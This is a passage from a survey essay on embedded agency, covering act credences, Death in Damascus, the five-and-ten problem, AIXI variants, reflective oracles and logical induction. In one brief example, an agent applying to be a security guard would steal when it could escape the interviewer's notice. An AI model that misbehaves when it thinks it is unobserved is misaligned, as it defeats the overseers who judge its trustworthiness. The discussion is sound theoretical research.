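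He answers the idleness argument in three ways. Even if act credences were useless, that would be no reason to discard them. A woman who thought yesterday that she would probably go to the film had evidence for this, and she doesn't lose it when she starts to deliberate. Act credences may also save effort, because there is little point in thinking hard about an unattractive option that the agent will almost certainly reject. Finally, they help to explain why some decisions are unstable.

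His example of an unstable decision is Death in Damascus. A man has to be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death, who is good at predicting him, will be waiting in one of them. If Death is right nine times out of ten, whichever city the man picks, and the man thinks it 80 per cent likely that he will go to Aleppo, the probability that Death is there is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so Damascus looks safer. But if he thinks it 80 per cent likely that he will go to Damascus, Aleppo looks safer. The two cities look equally safe only when he thinks he is equally likely to go to either. P(A) still does not appear in the formula for U(A), but it affects the probabilities of the hypotheses K, so it can change which act has the higher U(A).

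Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, argues that act credences help cause an act but never justify it. He thinks it is always a fallacy to reason that you should do something because you are likely to do it. As the filmgoer comes to see the film as the better choice, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she reaches certainty she has decided. Drawing on David Velleman's work, Joyce holds that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, so each increase in her confidence is also evidence that the increase was correct. Her growing confidence would be wishful thinking if it had no effect on the outcome.

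In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek argues that the strong thesis would do serious damage to Bayesian theory. Suppose that at noon you assign probability one half to ordering red wine at dinner. According to the thesis, that probability disappears when you begin to deliberate at seven, and a new one appears once you have ordered. Neither change is an instance of conditioning. Hájek also finds it odd that a stranger could have a probability for your choice while you, who know your own inclinations better, could not. He adds that if you carefully estimated what some agent will do and then discovered that you are the agent, it would be strange for the discovery to make your estimate vanish.

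### Levi's answer to Rabinowicz

Levi replies that the filmgoer cannot have the doubt that Rabinowicz describes. "Buy the bet and go to the film" is one of her options, and regarding something as an option means being sure that you will carry it out if you choose it. Someone who fears that she will buy the bet and then fail to go doesn't have that option. For her, going to the film is an event that may or may not happen, and Levi accepts that she can bet on it as she would on a stranger's plans. He concludes that Rabinowicz, in considering the bet "on its own", is no longer describing a person who is deliberating.

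This is a good defence of the table. But it doesn't settle whether the filmgoer has an act credence, because the table yields one only if we equate her probability with her betting rate, and Rabinowicz rejects that equation. Levi explicitly makes his conclusion depend on the equation. He now allows that someone may coherently have probabilities for her options while she deliberates, as long as they aren't used to calculate expected values, and he calls such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon". Joyce, on the other side, also calls act probabilities "a kind of epiphenomena", though he thinks an explanation of action needs them. They still disagree about whether a number that doesn't help to evaluate acts should be called a probability.

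### What the dispute is about

Liu and Price (2019, *Heart of DARCness*) think much of the disagreement is of this kind. They imagine a person whose phone estimates what he will do, even while he is deciding. He has act credences if we count the phone as part of him, but may have none if we don't. Similarly, Joyce and Ramsey describe nearly the same process in different words. Joyce treats an intention as a kind of belief, so forming an intention is forming a belief about what one will do. Ramsey kept intentions and beliefs apart, so for him the belief comes only after the intention.

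They also have an answer to Hájek's worry about disappearing probabilities. Before lunch, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it. She has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say she is 75 per cent confident now, but she hasn't yet reached a new figure. Such gaps are common because real people take time to revise their beliefs, and they don't undermine the theory. This answers the worry about gaps, but not all of Hájek's arguments. Marple has a gap because she hasn't yet absorbed new evidence, whereas a person who begins to deliberate may have found none.

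Liu and Price draw on the philosopher Richard Moran for a deeper explanation. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you answer by looking at the weather, not by examining your state of mind. Moran argues that the same is true of acts. A guest whose landlady asks "Will you have toast today?" answers by considering whether to have toast. If she then asks whether he expects to order toast today, he can only treat it as the same question. If she asked about tomorrow, he could answer by recalling his habits, but he can't answer that way about today without ceasing to decide. On this account, the filmgoer does know what she will do, by deciding to do it.

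Once we fix the terms, everyone in the debate can agree that a deliberating person may remember an earlier forecast or consult her phone, and that the forecast doesn't settle her choice. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, holds that a deliberating agent can create evidence about her act that outweighs the earlier evidence. Liu and Price would go further. Joyce says she may ignore the earlier evidence, whereas on Moran's view she no longer treats what she will do as a question for evidence.

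Whether agents can have credences about their own acts still matters to the man avoiding Death, who needs to know whether his current leaning should affect where he expects Death to be. A theory that allows act credences can imply a different answer from one that forbids them. Evidence about oneself also matters for hard tasks. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, discusses a would-be marathon runner who has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. Another runner has perfect discipline but must enter a lottery that gives her a 30 per cent chance of a place in the race. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat her own persistence as a lottery, since it is up to her whether she keeps training. She can still use her record when she plans, for instance by finding someone to train with. Vavova concludes that deliberation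 complicates prediction without ruling it out, which seems right about runners and smokers, though it gives no formula for how much the 30 per cent should count.

### A free input in a lawful world

A naturalist objects to the outside chooser on more basic grounds. The walker's brain obeys the same laws as the weather, so her act has no physical place to enter the world from outside. If the laws and the distant past determine what she will do, her act can be predicted from them at least as well as a twin could predict it. Fusco (2023) treats the laws as predictors when she defends causal decision theory against a challenge from Adam Elga. No chooser is exempt from the laws of nature, so if acts are "free inputs", they must be free in some other sense.

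People may be predictable even if they can defy any prediction they are shown. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes researchers with a machine that predicts people's behaviour. They show its predictions to Bob, who always tries to prove them wrong, so either the machine fails to predict him or he fails to rebel. We could build a lamp that switches on whenever it receives a forecast of "off" and stays dark whenever it receives a forecast of "on". No forecast shown to the lamp would come true, yet the lamp breaks no law of physics, and an observer who kept her forecast to herself could predict it perfectly. The same may hold for Bob. The difficulty arises because the forecast influences the behaviour it is about, and it arises again if Bob predicts himself and is inclined to do the opposite.

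Demski and Garrabrant add that someone who, unlike Bob, goes along with the predictions she hears is worse off than he is. The predictor can choose among the predictions that would come true, and so control what she does. A person's pattern of responses can protect her, but that pattern is also a fact about the world.

Huw Price locates the freedom in the agent's point of view. While deliberating, she treats her possible acts as if nothing outside had caused them, and as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects. This describes how she reasons, so her act can still have ordinary causes. Jenann Ismael similarly calls choices epistemic "wild cards", because a decision is a belief that makes itself true. Before the walker decides, no evidence obliges her to believe that she will take the umbrella, since whichever belief she settles on will turn out to be correct. Ismael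 counts this belief as knowledge, though of a degenerate kind. As with Joyce, the freedom covers only the present choice, so the walker still can't believe what she likes about the rain.

Price's description implies that you should act nasty in the twin dilemma, just as the outside chooser does, even though Price defends evidential decision theory. If your act is independent of everything but its effects, and your twin's act isn't one of them, then the probability that she is nice is the same whatever you do. The result might change if what counts as an effect depends on the agent's standpoint. According to *Decision and foreknowledge*, Price has argued that causal theorists should move towards such a subjectivist view of causation, at least because of cases in which people know the consequences of their choices in advance.

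A defender of the outside view may think that all this philosophy is unnecessary because a free input is only a modelling device. In the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, we represent an act as an *intervention*. We remove the arrows that lead into the act from its causes, set the act to a chosen value, and calculate what follows. An engineer does much the same when she changes a voltage in a circuit diagram, and she doesn't have to believe that the voltage is uncaused.

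The reply answers the charge of bad metaphysics, but we can't use it to decide which arrows to remove when the causes of an act also affect something else. For example, whatever makes you and your twin think alike is a cause of both your acts. We get the outside chooser's answer if we remove only the arrow into your act, and Dai's answer if we instead vary what the two of you have in common.

### Acts with probability zero

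If we admit act credences, as Jeffrey does, Emmy's division by zero returns, because U(A) is undefined when μ(A) = 0. This is harmless for Joyce's filmgoer, who becomes certain of her act only after comparing her options, but it is a serious problem for an agent that learns its act first. Standard Bayesian theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knew its own program and the relevant inputs would be certain of its act before it compared any options.

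One response is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. Ramsey thought that someone can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without any definite degree of belief in *p*, and several later writers also take conditional probabilities as basic. Levi allows something similar, because he thinks an option can have probability 0 and still be a serious possibility. The walker could then have a view about what would happen if she left the umbrella at home, even though she is sure she will take it.

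This removes the division by zero, but the ratio also tied the walker's conditional probabilities to her other probabilities. When μ(A) = 0, any number for the probability of getting wet given A satisfies the equation μ(wet and A) = μ(wet given A) × μ(A), because both sides are zero. She could be certain that leaving the umbrella behind would keep her dry, or certain that it would soak her, and either view would be consistent with the rest of her beliefs. So an agent could have coherent beliefs and still be badly wrong about the acts it rejects.

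### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how this could happen to an agent that relies on logic instead of probability. The agent can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its small universe, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. Before it acts, it searches for a proof of some sentence of the form

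"If I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*."

If the agent finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent searches for long enough, it will take the five, even though the ten is obviously better and is the default.

The sentence that causes the trouble is

P: "If I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0."

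Suppose P has a proof and the search finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. So if P is provable, P is true.

The agent can carry out this reasoning itself. Löb's theorem states that if a logical system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. So P is provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

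Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that taking the ten would bring nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the ten. Nothing in the reasoning is false, so more thought won't correct it. Experience won't correct it either, because the agent never takes the ten and so doesn't see what it would have received.

The first remedy they consider is for the agent to look for the shortest proofs about the results of its acts and then take whichever act comes out better. This works in the simple universe, because there are very short proofs that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10. But if the universe computed the same payoffs in a more complicated way, the genuine proofs would be longer. A spurious proof doesn't need to follow the details of the computation, so it may then be the shorter one.

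Another idea is to make the agent slightly uncertain whether its hardware will run its program correctly, or whether it really faces this problem. But if it is 95 per cent sure that it faces the problem, the spurious proof can still go through on the assumption that it does. Doubts about the hardware raise the same difficulty as Emmy's fit of madness, since the agent may expect to take the ten only if something has gone badly wrong.

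*Epsilon-exploration* goes further and makes the agent try each act with some small probability ε, so it learns that taking the ten yields 10. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case that has no bearing on its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent that is too sure of its next act does something else. In effect, the rule builds in Rabinowicz's weak thesis, because the agent can't stay certain of its own act.

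An agent that explores can still learn the wrong lesson, because an act may have different consequences as an unpredictable exception than as normal behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its program and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if it could get away with it. A rare, random theft might escape the interviewer's notice or seem too odd to punish, so stealing looks profitable when the agent explores. But an agent that normally stole would never get the job.

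The choice isn't puzzling from outside the problem, because we can replace the agent with one that takes the ten and see that it ends up richer. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this requires us to have already divided the universe into an agent and a hole into which agents fit, which solves most of the problem, and that the agent can't observe this division from the inside. People somehow reason about the choice safely. Someone who knows that she will take the ten may find it absurd to imagine taking the five, and may even think that she would have to be blind to do so. But she still expects to be worse off with the five, so her strange prediction does no harm. We don't yet know what a formal agent would need to reason as safely as she does.

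### Goals as predictions about oneself

All these remedies try to stop self-prediction from interfering with choice. An informal proposal from 2026 instead uses self-prediction to define what an agent wants. In this proposal, an embedded agent's model of the world includes a model of itself and of how it interacts with its surroundings. Some events in this self-model are probable but depend statistically on whether the agent acts to bring them about. The proposal identifies these events with the agent's goals.

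The walker, for instance, expects to arrive home dry because she expects to carry an umbrella. If she thought she would leave it behind, she would be much less confident of arriving dry. On this view, her confidence that she will be dry and its dependence on her own behaviour make being dry her goal. She doesn't first assign a utility to being dry and then work out what to do. Credences about one's own acts, which Spohn thought played no role, are therefore part of what it is to want something.

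The idea fits well with Joyce's self-fulfilling beliefs, but it has trouble with goals that people expect to miss. Vavova's runner gives herself a 30 per cent chance of keeping up her training, so finishing the marathon isn't a probable event in her self-model, though it may be what she wants most. The idea also has trouble with side effects. The walker expects to wear out her shoes, and this too is likely only if she keeps walking, but worn shoes are not her goal. The proposal could exclude them on the grounds that she doesn't walk *in order to* wear out her shoes, but then it would have to explain what "in order to" means without using the notion of a goal.

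## Bayesian learning when the agent's own actions are part of the data

An agent's record contains both what it did and what it observed. An agent that chooses from outside the world learns only from the observations, because it supplied the acts itself and they can't count for or against any hypothesis about the world. An embedded agent's hypotheses describe a world that includes the agent, and they may make some of its acts more likely than others. It therefore has to decide whether to treat its past acts as given or as evidence about that world.

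### What an umbrella shows about a valley

Suppose the walker doesn't know whether she lives in a wet valley, where it rains on 60 per cent of days, or a dry one, where it rains on 20 per cent. She thinks the two equally likely. She grew up there, and the climate shaped her habits. In a wet valley, someone with her upbringing takes an umbrella on 90 per cent of mornings, and in a dry valley on 30 per cent. One morning, without having seen a forecast, she takes her umbrella, and later it rains.

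If she treats her act as given, she multiplies the prior of each hypothesis only by the probability of rain under that hypothesis. This gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the wet valley and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the dry one, so the wet valley has probability 0.75. If she treats her act as evidence, she also multiplies by the probability of taking the umbrella. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27 and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, so the wet valley has probability 0.9.

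| Probability of the wet valley | At the start | After she takes the umbrella | After it rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act treated as given** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **Act treated as evidence** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The difference can also affect what she does. If her acts are treated as given, her probability of rain is 0.4 whether or not she takes the umbrella. If they are treated as evidence, it is 0.5 if she takes it and 0.25 if she leaves it. Suppose a dry walk with free hands is worth 10 to her, a walk with an umbrella 7 and getting wet 0. Leaving the umbrella is then worth 6 if her acts are given, so she takes it, and 7.5 if they are evidence, so she leaves it. A causal decision theorist will object that leaving the umbrella at home has no effect on how dry the valley is.

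However, the objection concerns today's choice. A causal theorist can agree that yesterday's umbrella is good evidence about the valley and still refuse to judge today's options by what choosing them would be evidence of. The case for learning from past acts is therefore stronger than the case for evidential decision theory, although formal models often include both.

The two ways of updating agree when every hypothesis gives the act the same probability, because the extra factor then cancels. If the walker knew exactly how she makes up her mind, she would learn nothing new about the valley from her act. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves more generally that if an agent's prior beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about its environment, updating on its acts doesn't change its predictions of percepts. The walker's beliefs aren't independent, since the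 climate influences both the weather and her habits.

### Joint AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take actions as inputs and return percepts. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, the most direct way to treat the agent's actions as data, like its percepts. Its hypotheses are programs that generate the whole history of alternating actions and percepts. As in AIXI, shorter programs get more weight. To predict the next percept, joint AIXI conditions on the history and on the action it is considering. It then plans as AIXI does. A program that has predicted the agent's actions well gains weight, so its predictions of percepts count for more. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails.

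Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a simple environment where every action is 0 or 1 and the percept is a reward equal to the action. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never properly learns this rule. The probability it gives the true percept keeps dropping below some fixed number less than 1. The probability it gives the whole run of true percepts is the product of these probabilities, so it shrinks to zero. If the fixed number were 0.9, fifty such drops would bring the product below 0.006. The original AIXI avoids this problem because one of its programs copies each action as the reward, and that program's prior weight sets a minimum for the probability of the run, whatever the actions are.

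The failure is connected to the probability that goes missing when AIXI's programs stop returning percepts. Suppose joint AIXI gives the percept 1 a probability of 0.6 and the percept 0 a probability of 0.02. *Normalization* rescales these to add up to 1, giving about 0.97 and 0.03. With normalization, joint AIXI learns every deterministic, computable environment that never stops, meaning that its probability for the true next percept approaches 1 however the agent acts. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

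Both results allow for the worst possible sequence of actions. Joint AIXI's beliefs cover histories that programs can generate, but it chooses its actions by finding the best policy under those beliefs, which no such program can do. The process that produces its history is therefore outside its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about the resulting actions, so they let an adversary choose them. But joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and it may never produce a sequence that defeats its learning. Nobody knows whether it would learn to act well in reasonable environments. The theorem about the copying environment shows only that some actions would stop it from learning.

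Wyeth and Hutter also describe a hybrid that keeps joint AIXI's programs but updates their weights only on percepts, as the walker does when she treats her act as given. The hybrid always gives the true percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI gives them, so the copying environment can't make it fail. This suggests that joint AIXI fails because of how it reweights its hypotheses, not because they include actions.

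### Why an ideal Bayesian is missing from its own hypotheses

Joint AIXI's difficulty is a failure of realizability, since its own way of choosing isn't among its hypotheses. When realizability holds, meaning that the true process has a positive prior probability, a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that a Bayesian's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This is true even if the world keeps changing and contains other agents who are learning too.

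A weaker guarantee holds without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant compare each hypothesis to an expert whom the agent trusts in proportion to its probability. Suppose an expert starts with a probability of 1/1,024. If we score each prediction by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the agent's total score will never fall more than log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits behind that expert's, however many predictions they make. AIXI therefore predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, even in a world that no program can compute. But this guarantee covers only predictions, and the known results about how well AIXI acts all assume realizability.

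An embedded Bayesian agent has trouble meeting the condition because its ideal policy requires averaging over all its hypotheses and then finding the best of all possible policies. This is usually harder than computing any single hypothesis, and a world that contains such an agent is then too hard to compute to be among its hypotheses. Adding the missing policy as an extra hypothesis may not help, because this changes the agent's beliefs and so may change its best policy.

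Some small sets of hypotheses do contain the agents that use them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, in which two players repeat the prisoners' dilemma forever. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a chosen round or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The set also includes a strategy that never defects unprovoked. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, the set contains a best reply. For example, if she is almost sure that the other will start defecting in round 10, her best reply may be to start in round 9, and that strategy is in the set. Game theorists say that such a set has a *grain of truth*. This set is tiny, though, and covers only one game, whose rules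 both players know.

### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a much more general solution in 2015. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Oracles usually form a hierarchy, because each can answer questions about weaker machines but not about programs that consult it. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that consult the oracle itself.

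The questions have the form "Is the probability that this program outputs A greater than *p*?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

This last provision avoids a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output A, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *r*, the program outputs A with probability 1 − *r*.

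- If *r* is greater than 1/2, the program is less likely than not to output A. The oracle should then always answer no, which makes *r* equal to 0.
- If *r* is less than 1/2, the program is more likely than not to output A. The oracle should then always answer yes, which makes *r* equal to 1.
- If *r* is 1/2, the probability of A is exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. The program is like the lamp that makes every forecast wrong, but it can't make the oracle's probability wrong.

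Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this device in 2015 to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. The oracle can also complete the predictions of programs that never finish, by dividing their missing probability among the possible outputs. Programs with such an oracle can compute the mixture of all the hypotheses and the best policy under it, so the agent's hypotheses can now describe its own policy. According to Wyeth and Hutter, this removes any reason to treat the agent's actions as if an adversary had chosen them. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein extended the solution to groups of agents in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their set of hypotheses contains the Bayesian agents that reason about it, so each agent can take the others' real strategies into account.

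Restoring realizability in this way requires agents that have unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. A program can approximate a suitable oracle, and its answers converge on the oracle's, but we can never tell how close they are. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein call their solution purely theoretical. The agents must also share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle selects one consistent set of mutual expectations and that the agents know which set this is. Real people often have to work out what others expect of them without such help.

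Realizability doesn't guarantee good decisions either. An agent convinced that any departure from its routine would be disastrous never departs from it, and all its predictions come true. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore recommend *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Agents using Thompson sampling eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

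### Self-AIXI

AIXI assumes that it will act optimally at every later step. *Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts its later actions. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, and it picks the action that would be best if it later acted as predicted.

Suppose an agent can take 3 units of reward now or go on to a second choice between 10 units and nothing. AIXI values going on at 10. If Self-AIXI assigns probability 0.2 to taking the 10 later, it values going on at 2 and takes the 3. If it assigns probability 0.5, it values going on at 5, so it goes on. At the second choice it takes the 10 and learns to expect sensible choices from itself. Credences about *later* acts therefore affect which act is best now, whereas Spohn thought an agent's credences about its own acts play no role in deciding.

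An agent that always took the 3 would never see itself make the second choice, so self-prediction doesn't automatically lead to good planning. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI under certain assumptions. One is again realizability, which here means that Self-AIXI's actual policy has to be among the policies it considers. They didn't construct a set of policies that meets this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using reflective oracles. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently gave a similar solution.

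Self-AIXI keeps separate beliefs about its own policy and its environment, updating the first on its actions and the second on its percepts. In the valley, it would learn from carrying an umbrella that it is the sort of agent that carries umbrellas, but it would learn nothing about the climate.

### One measure for the agent and its surroundings

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from November 2025, combines the two sets of beliefs. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, a single probability measure over histories of actions and percepts that describes the agent together with its surroundings, including any other agents. Like the walker who treats her act as evidence, the agent updates its beliefs about universes after each step, first on its action and then on its percept.

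The agent uses its mixture of universes to predict how likely it is to perform each act and how likely each percept is given that act. To evaluate a policy, it replaces its predictions of its own acts with that policy but keeps its predictions of percepts. The policy with the highest expected reward is the *embedded best response*. The agent can calculate it only if every possible history has positive probability, since otherwise it might have to divide by zero. Including a universe in which everything happens at random ensures this. But if all the other universes make an act very unlikely, the agent's predictions about what follows that act may still come mostly from the random universe.

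The theorem by Blackwell and Dubins still applies. If the real universe has positive prior probability, the agent's predictions of its own acts and percepts converge to the true probabilities. But the real universe now includes the agent, whose acts depend on its prior, so a different prior might have made a different universe the real one. An outside chooser's prior does not affect which environment is real. Ensuring that the real universe has positive prior probability therefore requires a special construction. The paper uses reflective oracles and, as an alternative, a universal predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor.

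### What the agent infers from resemblance

If the prior makes an agent's policy independent of its surroundings, the embedded best response is the same as the outside chooser's best policy. The new results concern agents that expect to resemble others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* measures expected resemblance using the log of the ratio between the joint probability of a policy and an environment and the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose you and your twin are each either always nice or always nasty. Your prior gives 0.45 to both being nice, 0.45 to both being nasty and 0.05 to each mixed case. Each twin has a 0.5 probability of being nice, so independence would give every combination 0.25. If both twins are nice, the resemblance is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits.

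Expecting resemblance can help the agent predict. It lowers the upper limit on the agent's total prediction loss in that universe from 2 bits to about 1.15, though the paper notes that the actual loss can be the same with or without it. The paper also proves that, compared with beliefs that rule out resemblance, beliefs that allow for it do at least as well on average, but the average weights the universes by those same beliefs.

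The main example is a repeated prisoners' dilemma between two agents that have the same prior and care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. An agent that is nasty to a nice one gets 3, and the nice one gets 0. Each agent begins with a probability α that the other is an exact copy of itself. Otherwise, it assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from a common pool. The two agents reason identically, so they always act alike, and each match is evidence that they are copies. After *k* rounds in which both are nasty,

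P(copy) = α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ),

where *mₖ* is the share of policies in the pool that would have been nasty in all *k* rounds.

If the other agent is a copy, an agent gets 1 more by being nice than by being nasty, because the copy does the same. If the other is independent, the agent gets 1 more by being nasty, whatever the other does. So the embedded best response is to be nice once P(copy) exceeds one half. Suppose α is 0.1 and *mₖ* is 0.05 + 0.95/2ᵏ, so that 5 per cent of the policies are nasty forever. P(copy) then rises from 0.10 to 0.17, 0.28, 0.40 and, after four rounds, just over 0.50, so the agents are nasty for four rounds and nice after that. If α is 0.04 instead, P(copy) never rises above 0.46, so they are always nasty.

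In both cases, nothing the agents observe in the long run contradicts their beliefs, so the outcome depends on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues for a high α because a prior that favours short descriptions gives more weight to universes with identical agents. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

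This is a good reason to expect copies, but it won't persuade the outside chooser, who would be nasty even to an agent she knew was a copy. The example assumes she is wrong, because the embedded best response follows evidential decision theory. The paper uses this theory because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities, but neither reason shows that following it is rational.

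Once the agents are certain that both will be nice, being nasty has probability zero, so conditioning on it brings back Emmy's division by zero. The paper avoids this by using a series of beliefs that approach certainty. Suppose an agent gives probability 1 − ε to both being nice and ε to both being nasty. However small ε is, the other agent is sure to be nasty if this one is, so it is best to be nice. If the agent instead gives probability ε to being nasty alone, the other is sure to stay nice, and being nasty brings 3. Both series approach the same certainty, so that certainty doesn't determine which conditional belief the agent should hold. When all the agents need a common standard, the paper takes the possible relations between their policies from outside, for instance from genetic kinship or a designer's rules.

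### Agents that their environment simulates

These agents all have ideal computing powers. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with an agent that takes up a finite part of its environment. The environment is a computer that can run any program and that updates each of its cells by the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, where a cell's next state depends only on its current state and the states of its eight neighbours. The agent is a machine made of the environment's cells, so the same rule determines everything it does.

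Lewandowski and colleagues first prove that the boundary between agent and environment can reappear in such a world. If nothing outside the agent can affect its internal cells except through its input cells, the agent is equivalent to a policy interacting with an external environment that it only partly observes. This partly defends the outside chooser's model, since an embedded agent can fit it exactly if the inputs are well defined. The hammer that might destroy AIXI's hardware would break the condition, because it would affect the internal cells without going through the input cells.

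The agent's capacity provably can't exceed what its finite internal state allows, so the agent can't produce every possible pattern of responses. A larger agent has more capacity but is still smaller than its world.

Another theorem shows that an agent that seeks *interactivity* is suboptimal if it stops learning. For learning agents, interactivity is the total future prediction error of a predictor that stays as it is now, minus the total for one that goes on learning. If the errors would add up to 12 without learning and 5 with it, interactivity is 7. An agent that stops learning has the same total in both cases, so its interactivity is zero. The theorem follows almost directly from this definition, and the result needn't hold for agents with other aims. A thermostat that keeps a room at the right temperature may lose nothing by never learning again.

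### Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence

A limited agent may also be unsure what its evidence is. Conditioning requires the walker to be certain that she took her umbrella, but she may have only a hazy memory of it. Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating on uncertain evidence.

Before she consults her memory of an earlier morning, the walker's probability that she took the umbrella then is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The probability of the wet valley is 0.75 if she took it and 0.125 if she left it. Suppose her memory raises the probability that she took it to 0.8. By Jeffrey's rule, the new probability of the wet valley is

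P′(wet) = P(wet | took) × P′(took) + P(wet | left) × P′(left)

= 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.625.

If the memory had made her certain, the rule would have given 0.75, the same answer as conditioning. If it had left her confidence at 0.6, the probability of the wet valley would have stayed at 0.5.

The rule assumes that the memory affects her beliefs about the valley only through her belief about the umbrella. If she remembers that the umbrella was dripping, she has also learned something about the weather, and the figures of 0.75 and 0.125 may no longer hold. The rule also doesn't determine whether the memory should raise the probability to 0.8 or to 0.7.

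Critics object that the order of experiences can matter. Suppose a second memory moves the probability that she took the umbrella to 0.5. The probability that the valley is wet then ends at about 0.44, but it would have ended at 0.625 if the memories had come in the reverse order. A defender can reply that 0.8 and 0.5 are her opinions after each experience and depend on what she believed before it, so the same memories in a different order needn't produce the same numbers. The rule also has the practical advantage over conditioning that it leaves her less than certain that she took the umbrella, so a later discovery can still change her mind.

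### Logical induction

Jeffrey's rule still assumes that the agent knows how its beliefs bear on one another. To learn from its own act, an agent has to know how probable each hypothesis makes that act. If a hypothesis is a long program, the agent may not be able to run it in time. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent might know the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe but still be unable to work out most of what follows. They call this *logical uncertainty*, and a standard Bayesian has none because she knows all the consequences of her beliefs.

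An agent could start with imperfect probabilities for mathematical statements and condition on each theorem as it proves it. Demski and Garrabrant explain that this fails because no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. The agent's prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and its probabilities may fluctuate forever.

An alternative is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016 and which Demski uses to estimate utilities. It is like a market in which traders buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays 1 if someone proves the statement, and its price, which changes from day to day, is the agent's probability for that statement. Bayesians traditionally require that no series of bets guarantee the agent a loss, but an agent can meet this requirement only if it knows all the consequences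 of its beliefs. Logical induction requires only that no trader who can work out its bets quickly can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

Suppose the market keeps a price of 0.3 for each of many claims that a certain distant digit of pi is a 7, and about a tenth of these claims turn out to be true. A trader who sells shares at that price gains 0.2 per share on average, without knowing how to calculate pi. The market can prevent endless profits of this kind only if its prices move towards 0.1 and stay near it until there is time to calculate the digits.

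The market can also price statements about its own prices. For each day, there is a statement that is true exactly when its own price that day is below one half. If these statements were always priced clearly below one half, traders would profit by buying them, and if they were always priced clearly above it, by selling them. The prices therefore approach one half, much as the reflective oracle has to answer at random in a similar case. Unlike the oracle, a logical inductor can be computed by a program, although the known method is far too slow to use. Its guarantees also concern the long run, so the prices on any particular day may be poor estimates.

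An agent that uses logical induction can know its own program without being certain what it will do next. Once it has acted, it can learn from the act as from any other fact. The acts it rejects are harder to learn about. In the five-and-ten problem, traders could bet on how much the agent would get if it took the ten, with the bet cancelled if it takes the five. If the agent always takes the five, these bets are always cancelled, so no trader can profit by correcting the price that makes the ten look worthless.

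## Copies, uncertainty about which one you are, and shared preferences

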